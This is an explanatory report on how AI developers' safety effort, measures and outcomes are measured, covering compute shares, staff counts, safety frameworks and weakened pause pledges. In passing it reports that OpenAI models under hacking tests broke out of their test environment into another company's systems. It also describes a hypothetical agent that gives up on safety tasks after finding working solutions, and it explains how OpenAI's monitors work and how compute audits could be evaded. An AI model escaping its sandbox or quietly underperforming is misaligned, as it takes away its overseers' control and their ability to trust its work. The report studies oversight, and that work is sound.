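# Measuring and Reporting the Safety Performance of AI Developers

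## The steps between safety work and less harm

The safety performance of an AI developer is how well the company keeps its AI systems from causing harm. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large models, general-purpose programs that write text, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer, and sell access to businesses and the public. A model that can draft a business letter can also draft a fraudulent one, so governments, customers and the companies themselves want figures on safety. Developers report how many people work on safety, which tests a model went through before release, what share of dangerous requests it refused and, sometimes, what harm people suffered.

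Safety effort is the staff, money, computing power and time that a developer puts into safety. A safety measure is something the developer puts in place, such as a test before release, a filter or a rule on when to stop. Realised harm is injury, loss or damage that has already happened to people, property or institutions. A developer can spend heavily on measures that do not work, or spend almost nothing and see little harm because hardly anyone uses its product.

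Outsiders get most of the figures from documents that the developers write themselves. A system card is published with a new model and describes its capabilities, its tests and its safeguards (the safety measures in or around a model in use). A safety framework is a standing policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A risk report gives the developer's judgement of how much danger its models pose, with its reasons.

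Readers of safety reports want different things. A regulator looks for broken rules or rules that need changing. A bank that wants to offer its clients a chatbot needs to know whether the model is suitable, while an investor wants to price the risk of lawsuits and bans. Staff check whether their employer keeps its promises, and members of the public mostly want to know whether they and their children can use the product safely. A count of safety engineers may help a manager plan next year's budget, but a parent learns almost nothing from it.

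### A filter against fraud

The path from safety spending to less harm has four steps: effort, measures applied, measures that work, and less harm. Suppose a developer finds that swindlers are using its chatbot to write messages impersonating banks. It hires ten engineers, which is effort. They build and switch on a filter, a second program that reads each request and blocks those that ask for help with fraud, so the developer has now applied a measure. In tests the filter blocks 95 of every 100 fraudulent requests, so the measure works, at least under test conditions. If fewer people then lose their savings to swindlers because of the filter, there is less harm.

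Each step can go well while the next one fails. The engineers may spend their year on other projects, or finish a filter that the company leaves switched off because it slows the product down. They may also install the filter in the company's own app but forget to add it to the version that business customers build into theirs. Evaluators of social programmes have long found similar gaps. According to University of Wisconsin Extension's *Background Information on Logic Models*, some evaluators trying to assess a programme's impact found that the programme did not exist, or that its staff were not running it in a way that could produce the expected results.

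A safety measure can also be fully in place and do little. *Using Leading Indicators to Improve Safety and Health Outcomes* (2019), from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, gives the example of a car assembly line where 22 workers are injured in a year by tripping and falling, mostly over tools and air hoses. The employer has workers clear the floor every day, but the falls continue because they clear it in the afternoon and it is cluttered again by the time work starts in the morning. The checklist accurately records that the floor is cleared daily, and an inspector who saw only the checklist would have been satisfied. Similarly, an AI developer could accurately report that its fraud filter runs on every request, even if the filter reacts only to the word "fraud".

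A safety measure can do well in tests and still reduce harm only slightly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose scammers make 1,000 attempts a month with a chatbot's help, and one in twenty finds a victim, for a total of 50 victims. The developer then adds a filter that blocks 95% of fraudulent requests in its tests. Real scammers disguise their requests, perhaps by asking for "a polite reminder from a bank", so the filter stops only 400 of the 1,000 attempts. In 300 of those 400 cases, the scammer switches to another company's chatbot and continues. That leaves 900 attempts and 45 victims, a 10% reduction.

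Working out that 10% requires an estimate of how many victims there would have been without the filter (the counterfactual), which the test score doesn't provide. *Methodologies For AI Safety Evaluation*, a discussion paper from the Singapore Conference on AI, similarly concludes that, across the field, purely technical tests cannot establish how much harm a system has added, and that evaluators need a baseline from before its release.

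Much of the research on indicators nevertheless measures the model rather than its effects on people. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 indicators of how well AI systems keep to ethical principles such as fairness and privacy, from 257 academic papers. About 57% assess the model, 43% its output, and 25% what happens between the output and the person using it (one indicator can fall under several headings). They found that many indicators have little connection to where people experience harm. Their search covered academic computing papers and closed in February 2024, so the shares do not describe what developers now publish. The shares do suggest that ready-made indicators mostly cover steps well before the final one, the reduction of harm.

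### Programme evaluation and health care

The distinction between effort and result is much older than AI. In the 1960s, public spending on American social programmes grew quickly, and researchers began to ask what the money achieved. Caro (1971), in *Readings in Evaluation Research*, reports that Edward Suchman separated effort (the amount of action) from effect (its results), and added process (how the effect came about) and efficiency (effect in relation to cost). Caro also described how much official judgement rested on inputs alone. Accrediting agencies graded schools on teachers' qualifications and the ratio of library books to students. Welfare agencies counted their contacts with clients, which they already recorded, because they usually could not afford to follow clients up afterwards. An AI developer is in much the same position, because it has complete logs of the requests its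 filter blocked but cannot see whether a victim lost money.

The US Agency for International Development had a related problem. A study it commissioned in 1969 of how it evaluated its projects found that managers justified projects by their ultimate benefits but did not want to answer for those benefits, because too much lay outside their control. Many ended up accepting responsibility for no results. The remedy was a planning grid, described in Practical Concepts Incorporated's *The Logical Framework* (1979). The grid has four levels (inputs, outputs, purpose and goal), and planners treat each link between levels as a hypothesis and write its assumptions beside it. In the guide's rice-growing project, trained farmers and a supply of seed and fertiliser lead to a bigger harvest if enough rain falls, and a bigger harvest leads to higher incomes if prices hold. Uncertainty grows at each level.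 The manager is accountable for producing the outputs, but for the purpose need only do what a reasonable person would do to achieve it.

That division of blame is fair, and it also applies to the fraud filter. The developer can be held responsible for whether the filter runs and what it blocks, but the total amount of fraud also depends on banks, police and rival chatbots. However, the same division gives a company a respectable reason to stop reporting where its control ends, which may leave nobody counting the victims.

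Later versions kept the same logic under different labels. The W.K. Kellogg Foundation's *Logic Model Development Guide* (2004) uses five stages (resources or inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and impact) and connects them with "if ... then" statements. It allows one to three years for short-term outcomes and seven to ten for impact. Developers release new models every few months, so on that timetable a model would be out of use long before anyone could judge its impact.

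Avedis Donabedian's *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966, reprinted 2005), the classic statement in health care, sorts the evidence on quality into structure, process and outcome. Structure covers the setting, including buildings, equipment, staff qualifications, organisation and finance. Process is what doctors do, for example whether they took a full history and had grounds for their diagnosis. Outcome is what happens to the patient, measured by recovery, restored function or survival. Structure is the easiest to check because it is concrete, but Donabedian warned that its relationship to the other two is often not well established. Many things besides medicine affect outcomes, some outcomes take decades to appear, and one cannot tell from a bad outcome which part of the care was at fault. Donabedian still concluded that outcomes are, by and large, "the ultimate validators" of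 the quality of care.

Donabedian was also wary of the records behind the figures. At one hospital, the pathologist had reported an overgrowth of the womb lining in 60 to 65% of one kind of tissue sample, when the true share was between 5 and 8%. In a study that asked hospital staff and well-informed local people to rate their community hospitals, 89% of the answers were "very good" or better and almost none were "poor", but the ratings still put the hospitals in a fairly consistent order. The grades AI companies give themselves may likewise be too high, even if differences between the grades carry some information.

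The schemes line up roughly as follows.

| Step | In the fraud example | W.K. Kellogg Foundation | Donabedian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Ten engineers | Resources (inputs) | Structure |
| Measures applied | The filter runs on every request | Activities and outputs | Structure and process |
| Measures that work | The filter blocks fraudulent requests | Short-term outcomes | Process |
| Less harm | Fewer people lose money | Longer-term outcomes and impact | Outcome |

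Donabedian's framework fits AI least well in its middle category, process. He counted intermediate results as part of process, which would put a filter's blocking rate in the same category as its installation. For AI, the two need separate rows because a developer can easily report that a safeguard exists without reporting how often it succeeds.

### Hazards, incidents and two kinds of indicator

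Counting harm requires a definition of what counts, and the usual starting point is an OECD paper by Perset and Aranda (2024). *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Deliberate misuse counts as use and financial loss counts as harm to property, so it is an AI incident when a pensioner pays a swindler after reading a message that a chatbot wrote.

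An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. This includes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, as when the pensioner reads the message, grows suspicious and deletes it. Safety engineers use "hazard" more for a condition than for an event. Rismani and colleagues define it as a state in which some property of a system has moved outside its expected limits. A filter that crashed overnight would meet that definition even if no swindler took advantage of the failure.

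A leading indicator, such as the share of safeguards that pass inspection, changes before harm occurs, which gives people time to act. A lagging indicator, such as an injury count, measures harm that has already happened. OSHA recommends using leading indicators to drive change and lagging indicators to judge whether the change was effective.

Near misses can be classed as either leading or lagging indicators. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for chemical plants from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), classes them as lagging because a control has already failed. Under the definitions above, which separate the two by whether harm has occurred, a count of near misses is a leading indicator. Near misses are worth counting either way because, as HSE observes, chance alone often determines whether a failure ends in a minor upset or a catastrophe.

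An accurate lagging indicator can still mislead people who read too much into it. On 23 March 2005, explosions and a fire at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Before the disaster, the company's personal injury figures had been falling, and executives said they thought safety was improving. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, recounts in its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013) that process safety, the prevention of catastrophic accidents, was getting worse at Texas City over the same period. An independent panel later concluded that BP had misread its injury rates, as CBS News reported in *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*. The rates showed a real fall in everyday injuries, but they didn't measure the risk of a catastrophe. In the same way, a drop in fraud complaints would be no evidence about whether a model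 helps people break into computer networks.

Counts of harm also need to be compared with exposure, which is the amount of use over which harm could have occurred, measured in users, requests or, for driverless cars, miles. Suppose requests to the chatbot grow from 100 million to 300 million a month, and the frauds linked to it grow from 200 to 300. The count has risen by half, while the rate has fallen from two per million requests to one. The rate is the better guide to whether each use has become safer, but the count still matters to the police, who have 100 more frauds a month to deal with.

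### Four questions for any indicator

A reader who meets a safety figure can put four questions to it:

1. Does it track harm?
2. Can it support a comparison across developers?
3. How soon does it move?
4. How easily can a developer improve it without improving safety?

The count of ten engineers does poorly on most of these. A company could employ ten engineers and still have any amount of fraud. One company may count only researchers as safety staff while another includes lawyers and content moderators, so comparing their counts means little until both use the same definition. The count does change quickly, rising the day the engineers start work, but a company can also raise it by renaming a team.

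The filter's 95% score measures a step closer to harm, though the invented case above shows that the connection can still be loose. Two developers' scores are comparable only if both ran the same requests under the same conditions. Producing a new score takes hours or days. A developer can raise its score by testing with crude requests that no competent scammer would send, or by making the filter so broad that it also blocks people who ask how to recognise a scam.

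Money lost by victims is a direct measure of harm, though it covers only the losses that someone has recorded. The figures arrive late and are hard to compare, because developers have different numbers of users in different countries, and other companies' products and police work also affect the total. Fabricating figures is risky for a company, but even without fabrication the number of reports can fall for bad reasons. OSHA warns that workers who see no response to their hazard reports may stop making them, and customers who get no answer from a complaints form may well do the same.

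Indicators that change early tend to be easy to improve without reducing harm, while those that record harm change late and reflect many causes. HSE therefore sets one leading and one lagging indicator for each important control, which it calls "dual assurance". For the fraud filter, the leading indicator could be the score on a weekly test with new requests written by people who did not build it, and the lagging indicator could be the number of frauds linked to the chatbot per million requests. If the test score stays at 95% while the fraud rate rises, the most likely explanations are that the test requests no longer resemble real ones or that fraudsters have found a way around the filter, so the engineers can investigate those first.

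## Safety effort in staff, money and computing power

A company can measure its safety effort more easily than the results of that effort, because it controls the staff, money and computing power involved. Yet developers publish few figures on these resources, and the figures they do publish use different definitions and totals.

### Computing power

Large models need huge numbers of specialised chips, and a chip cannot run a safety experiment while it is training a stronger model. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides these chips' work into capability research (making models more powerful), safety research and serving customers. Gan notes that Anthropic describes its computing power, or compute, as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among such uses. The company therefore largely chooses how much goes to safety. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic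 details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that compute is also "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

Anthropic released its own figures on 17 September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover one week, 13 to 20 July 2026. About 6% of the compute for AI research and development went to safety work. The share was about 12% within the research and development carried out by AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks with little supervision.

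Safety work here includes alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Alignment research tries to make models act as people intend, interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside them, and evaluations test what they can and will do. Anthropic noted that safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models. Business Today reports that Anthropic also called the estimates conservative and acknowledged that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips.

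A single week is a short sample, and safety's share can change without any change in safety work. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of research compute a week, 6 of them for safety, and then pauses a non-safety training run that uses 40 units. If those chips sit idle, safety's share of the compute in use rises from 6% to 10%, even though safety work still uses 6 units.

If both shares are accurate, AI-driven work used at most half of Anthropic's research compute, because 12% of half is already 6% of the total. If it used a quarter, safety's share of the remaining research compute was about 4%.

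Several news outlets misreported what the 6% and 12% were shares of. Ghaffary wrote in the Bloomberg story *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12% of the company's computing resources went toward safety monitoring, and Scripps News gave the same range. Both turned two separate shares into a range and replaced research compute with all compute. They also replaced safety research with monitoring, perhaps because Anthropic's report had a separate section on monitoring its agents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the 6% correctly but describes the 12% as the share of all research compute used by AI-driven work, which would make it a figure about automation.

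Safety's share of compute is considerably smaller when measured against all compute than against research and development compute alone. According to Gan, serving paying customers makes up at most 27 to 38% of Anthropic's compute spending, based on the company's accounts, and the rest includes research, model development and internal use. If research and development took 65% of all compute, safety would take about 4% of the total.

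OpenAI published a different kind of figure in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The background was alarming. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, recounts that OpenAI models under test for hacking skills had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting company. OpenAI also could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework. The company responded by expanding its monitoring, which it estimated would add roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. (Inference is the running of a model, as opposed to its training.)

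Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains how that 20% is used. Classifiers, small programs that sort inputs into categories, inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, it expects them to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

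This 20% is not comparable with Anthropic's 6%. If a developer uses 100 units of compute for inference and monitors 30 of them, a 20% overhead on those 30 is 6 units, or 6% of the original inference and an even smaller share of total compute. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, warned that the figure is not 20% of all OpenAI's internal inference. eWeek, in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, nevertheless wrote of dedicating a fifth of an advanced computing cluster to the task. Even if OpenAI monitored everything on a cluster, monitoring would add 20 units to every 100 and so take up a sixth of the new total.

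The two companies also counted different activities. Anthropic's share covers research, which may lead to better safeguards in future, while OpenAI's overhead comes from running a safeguard already in use. A developer could put a lot of resources into either one and almost none into the other.

OpenAI's announcement also described safety efforts that a compute share would not capture. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security reports that stricter security requirements caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research. Such delays may cost a company competing with rivals more than the monitoring does, but outsiders cannot estimate that cost.

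### Staff

The best-known count of safety staff comes from outside the companies. In March 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, whose column Mint republished, asked the major developers how many people they employed on safety. They declined to give figures, so the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. It identified 373 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which is at most 3.4% of the companies' estimated total of more than 11,000 employees.

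Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. It counted people who align models with human values, keep systems secure or prevent chatbots from triggering psychosis in users. It looked beyond job titles because many researchers at these companies have only the title "member of technical staff".

The method misses people whose public profiles do not mention safety, as the columnist acknowledged, and it counts some people whom few would call safety staff. The column describes the 373 as working full time on safety, but Glass.ai included "fellows" on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders who find flaws.

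OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, but again declined to provide their own. xAI did not reply. Anthropic gave the most specific answer, saying that Glass.ai's figure of 119 for the company "materially understates" how many Anthropic staff work mainly on making advanced AI less dangerous, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams. That may well be true, but nobody can check it without a figure. Even if Glass.ai found only half of the safety staff at the four companies, they would still make up less than 7% of employees. The count is good enough to show that people in recognisable safety roles are a small minority, but too rough to rank the four companies.

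Anthropic's objection also shows that any headcount can understate or overstate part-time safety work. Suppose 500 engineers each spend a tenth of their time on safety. They do as much safety work as 50 full-time specialists, but a search for safety roles would find none of them. The company could also tell the public that all 500 "work on safety". Counting hours would avoid both errors if engineers recorded their hours honestly and agreed on which ones to count.

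### Publications and promises

With so little data from inside the companies, some outsiders have turned to published research. The blog post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covered 59 publications from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 from Google DeepMind, which a language model classified by title. The biggest surprise was a clear downward trend in the share of Anthropic's publications that concerned safety. The author suggested that Anthropic might be doing as much safety research as before, while its product teams had started to publish more.

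That explanation is plausible, and it applies to any count of publications. Companies may prefer to keep capability research secret from competitors, which would raise the safety share of what they publish. The samples are also small. OpenAI's has 59 publications, so reclassifying one moves its safety share by 1.7 percentage points, and the right category is often unclear from the title. A paper on making models follow instructions more reliably could count as either safety or capability research.

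Companies also make promises about future effort. In 2023 OpenAI announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI that is much more capable than people. According to Gan, OpenAI also pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Mint describes the pledge more loosely, as a promise to use 20% of the company's computing power on safety research.

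OpenAI promised much less than that in its original wording. Suppose it had 100 units of compute in 2023 and set aside 20 of them for the team. If its total doubled every year, it would have 1,600 units after four years, and the same 20 units would be 1.25% of the total. The wording is also unclear about whether the team would have 20 units throughout the four years or a smaller amount that added up to 20.

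Less than a year after the announcement, the team no longer existed and both leaders had left the company. To check whether OpenAI had kept its promise, an outsider would need to know how much compute it had secured by mid-2023 and how much its alignment researchers had used since. A pledge can serve as an indicator only if the company later reports its progress on it, using the same units and starting point.

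### What counts as safety work

Measuring safety effort in money would make comparisons easier by putting salaries and chips on one scale. None of the disclosures described so far includes a safety budget in dollars. Gan cites a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Whether a company meets such a target depends heavily on the definition of safety.

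The table describes an imaginary developer with a technical budget of $1 billion a year. It adds one kind of work at a time, starting with the work that almost everyone would call safety.

| Type of work | Annual cost | Safety share if everything up to this row counts |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | $30 million | 3% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities before release | $20 million | 5% |
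| Running filters and monitoring | $60 million | 11% |
| Security against theft of models and break-outs by agents | $50 million | 16% |
| Training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | $90 million | 25% |
| All other technical work | $750 million | |

The company could truthfully report 5% or 25%. If it also spends $1 billion on serving customers and includes that in the total, the two figures fall to 2.5% and 12.5%. The highest of these four shares is ten times the lowest, even though the company's actual spending is the same in each case.

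The last $90 million is the hardest to classify. A model that follows instructions well is less likely to delete a customer's files by mistake, and it is also a better product. The developer would probably have paid for most of this training even if it cared nothing about safety. One could count just the amount beyond what the developer would have spent for commercial reasons alone, but only the developer is in a position to estimate that.

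Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, approach the same boundary from the capabilities side. They want a definition that lawmakers or companies could use to limit the compute that goes into making AI more capable, a policy known as pacing. They think the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification and expect companies to relabel work to get around a limit, so they prefer to err by counting harmless work as capability research. The simplest definition they mention counts everything an AI company does as capability research, which would give every developer a safety share of zero.

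That bias makes sense for a speed limit, since a loophole would defeat its purpose. A company that wants to look responsible will tend to do the opposite and count doubtful work as safety. Two reports on the same company could therefore differ widely even if both authors applied their definitions honestly.

Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little compute as negligible, which is reasonable for their purpose but would be a mistake in an assessment of safety effort. An 84-page "constitution" guides the behaviour of Anthropic's model Claude, and according to Mint, one person was its main author. Writing it used almost no compute and adds little to a headcount, yet it may affect Claude's behaviour more than many large experiments do. Staff and compute figures should therefore be reported together, because each leaves out work that the other can capture.

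### Why equal effort can have unequal results

Even with a perfect definition of safety effort, it would be unclear how much each unit of effort achieves. According to Mint, Google DeepMind's work on protein folding, which earned its chief executive a share of a Nobel Prize, came largely from a core team of about a dozen people in a workforce of roughly 4,000. Productivity in safety research may vary just as much, so a company with 50 safety researchers could easily achieve more than one with 100.

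AI agents now do part of the research, which adds another source of variation. Suppose a developer gives an agent equally hard coding tasks from safety and capability research. The agent completes 16% of the capability tasks but only 10% of the safety tasks, because it sometimes gives up on a safety task after finding a working solution.

At those rates, the developer would need about 1.6 times as many attempts at safety tasks to complete the same number. A report on compute would count every attempt as safety effort, including those in which the agent gave up on a solution that worked. If nobody noticed the difference, the company's managers would also overestimate how much safety work they were getting. Anthropic's 12% covers work that agents carry out, so it too measures the compute they used rather than what they achieved.

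Gan's model is an attempt to link safety compute to risk with explicit mathematics. Gan imagines a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers over a period of very rapid progress. The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The chance of this in any month, provided that it has not happened yet, is called the hazard:

hazard = (risk from time spent at the current capability level + risk from advancing to the next) × e^(−S)

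S is the stock of safety knowledge. It starts at zero, and each time it grows by about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), every later hazard is half of what it would otherwise have been. The stock grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%))

Gan starts from a safety share of 5%, at which knowledge takes about 8 months to halve the hazard. A 10% share shortens this to 6.7 months and a 20% share to 5.4, so each extra unit of compute helps less than the one before. Knowledge gained early also protects against everything that comes later, so Gan finds that a developer should use more of its safety compute near the beginning, relative to the compute it gives customers.

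In the main result, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% if the developer moves compute from customers to safety research, within a set limit on what customers lose. With a starting probability of 25%, it falls to 14%.

These percentages depend on inputs that nobody has measured. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. Gan chose 0.086 so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability to 40%, another judgement from the same example. The two halves in the formula are also assumptions. One means that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute, so even a developer with a safety share of zero would halve the hazard in about 16 months. Gan states that the numbers are not estimates.

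Some inputs are supported by data, such as the growth of compute, which Gan compares with Anthropic's spending. Gan assumes that 5% of all compute goes to safety and cites Anthropic's 6% for comparison, but Anthropic's figure is a share of research compute only. With another 50% going to capability research, Gan's 5% equals 9% of research compute, 1.5 times the share Anthropic reported.

Gan's model assumes that more safety compute lowers risk, so this result is not evidence that it does so in practice. The model is more useful for showing that researchers would need to know how quickly safety knowledge grows with compute, and how much that knowledge reduces danger, before they could use a compute share to support a claim about risk.

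### Auditing compute shares

Outsiders currently cannot check a developer's compute figures for themselves. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor key figures, including the ones it published in September. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes a standard system for the whole industry, in which companies would regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and customers, and outside auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support.

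*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of what such a report might look like. In the example, capability research takes 64% of compute, customers 19%, safeguard classifiers 4% and other research, including safety, another 4%. Listing classifiers separately is an improvement because it would prevent the confusion between safety research and running safeguards that makes the Anthropic and OpenAI figures hard to compare.

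On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how an audit would work. The company records every job its chips perform in a database, including the type of work, the user, the model and the number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). It then adjusts for differences between types of chip, sorts the jobs into capability research and other uses, and publishes the totals. The auditor has to look for both missing and mislabelled jobs. Lifland points out that a company could get around almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on chips nobody is monitoring effectively.

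Verifying that the chips exist and are in use is easier than verifying what they are used for. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training or inference, but that it is harder to distinguish safety research from capability research, and that genuine safety research can also make models more capable. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional checks could limit the error to about 6% even in that case.

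An error of that size would be tolerable for their purpose of confirming a large cut in capability research, which in their example falls from 64% of compute to 19%. But safety research takes up only 4% of compute in that example. If the 6% means percentage points of total compute, the error would be larger than safety research's entire share, and an auditor could not reliably distinguish a developer that uses 4% of its compute for safety research from one that uses 8%.

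## Safety measures that a developer has put in place

Staff and chips reduce harm only through the safety measures they produce. A developer can make three different claims about a measure. For example, it can promise to filter requests for help with weapons, report that it has installed the filter, or report that the filter checked every request over the past year. Safety reports often merge these claims, so "we filter dangerous requests" could mean any of the three.

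Accountants who audit a company's internal controls assess the design of a control separately from its operation. For example, a company may require two managers to sign every payment above $10,000. The design is sound if no employee can get around the rule alone. The auditor tests its operation by drawing a sample of payments from the whole year and checking for both signatures. Firms that store other companies' data commission two kinds of audit report based on this distinction. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often six to twelve months.

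An auditor could treat a developer's fraud filter the same way, first checking what it should block and where the company has connected it, then going through the logs. A small sample can miss a failure. If the filter was off on 10 days of the year, an auditor who checks 40 days at random has about a 31% chance of missing all of them. The logs make it feasible to check all 365 days.

Most of the public evidence concerns promises, because developers publish their policies but release few operating records.

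### What the safety frameworks promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted how many of the twelve frameworks contain each of nine elements.

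| Element | Policies containing it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows its policy | 12 |
| Rules for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security against theft of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Evaluations that bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

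Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which the developer promises stronger protection.

The table records only whether an element is present, so a firm commitment and a vague intention count the same. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the same twelve companies' promises in much more detail. The researchers work or worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. Their 65 criteria come from a model of risk management that draws on industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole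 process. A company could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary) on each criterion, and "we may consider" earned less than "we will".

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. Scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues used a standard they call aspirational, so 34% does not mean that Anthropic is a third of the way to being safe. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, but this result deserves some caution because SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, as the paper discloses.

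The frameworks are vaguest on the details readers would most want. No company scored above 10% for stating in numbers how well its safeguards against misuse must work, such as by setting a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). None defined the risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

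The difference between counting promises and grading them is clearest for commitments to halt development or deployment. METR found conditions for halting development in eight policies, but Stelling and colleagues gave five of those eight companies 25% or less on that point, and no company more than 50%. METR also counted xAI among the nine companies with conditions for halting deployment, though xAI wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

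Even a high grade would be weak evidence of a measure's quality. A company could score well for defining a threshold clearly, but set it so high that a dangerous model would reach the public before crossing it. Companies also get credit for promises whether or not they keep them. In its framework, xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that would have contained them. An earlier draft of the framework had specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, published a month after the model, omitted them.

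### Pledges to pause

The leading developers have weakened their promises to stop work, which are the hardest promises to keep. Anthropic's policy used to require it to pause training temporarily if its models' capabilities grew faster than it could put the necessary safety procedures in place. The company dropped this rule in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses.

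Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the more careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", a line PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes from the new policy. The second was political. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports the company's statement that governments now put competitiveness and growth first and that discussion of safety had made little headway at the US federal level.

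In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of nine developers, reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. The details differ from company to company:

- Anthropic may now weigh its risks against those of competitors when it decides whether to go ahead. If that comparison plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must approve explicitly.
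- OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in view of the risks that other developers' systems already pose. It must acknowledge this publicly, the overall risk of severe harm must not rise, and its safeguards must still be more protective than the others'.
- Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, in the judgement of one of the index's reviewers. Its chief executive, like Anthropic's, had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, Semafor reports.
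- Meta has also retreated from its pause commitments, according to the same reviewer.

The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that its panel includes several prominent people who share its concerns. But the frameworks are public, so anyone can compare the old wording with the new. The changes also began before the 2026 headlines about them. OpenAI's current framework dates from April 2025, and the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues graded already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival had developed the same dangerous capabilities without such safeguards.

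Anthropic's argument about competition has some force, because the public may be no safer if a careful company stops and a careless one takes its customers. The reviewers object that promises which depend on competitors encourage a race to the bottom. Suppose four developers each promise to pause unless a rival carries on. If one refuses to pause, the other three can continue without breaking their promises. An outsider has to investigate the whole industry to tell whether a developer has broken such a promise.

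The change also damages trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing it before the company had to act on the old rule, but argues that people had relied on the company's promises and that future agreements between developers and governments will now be harder to reach.

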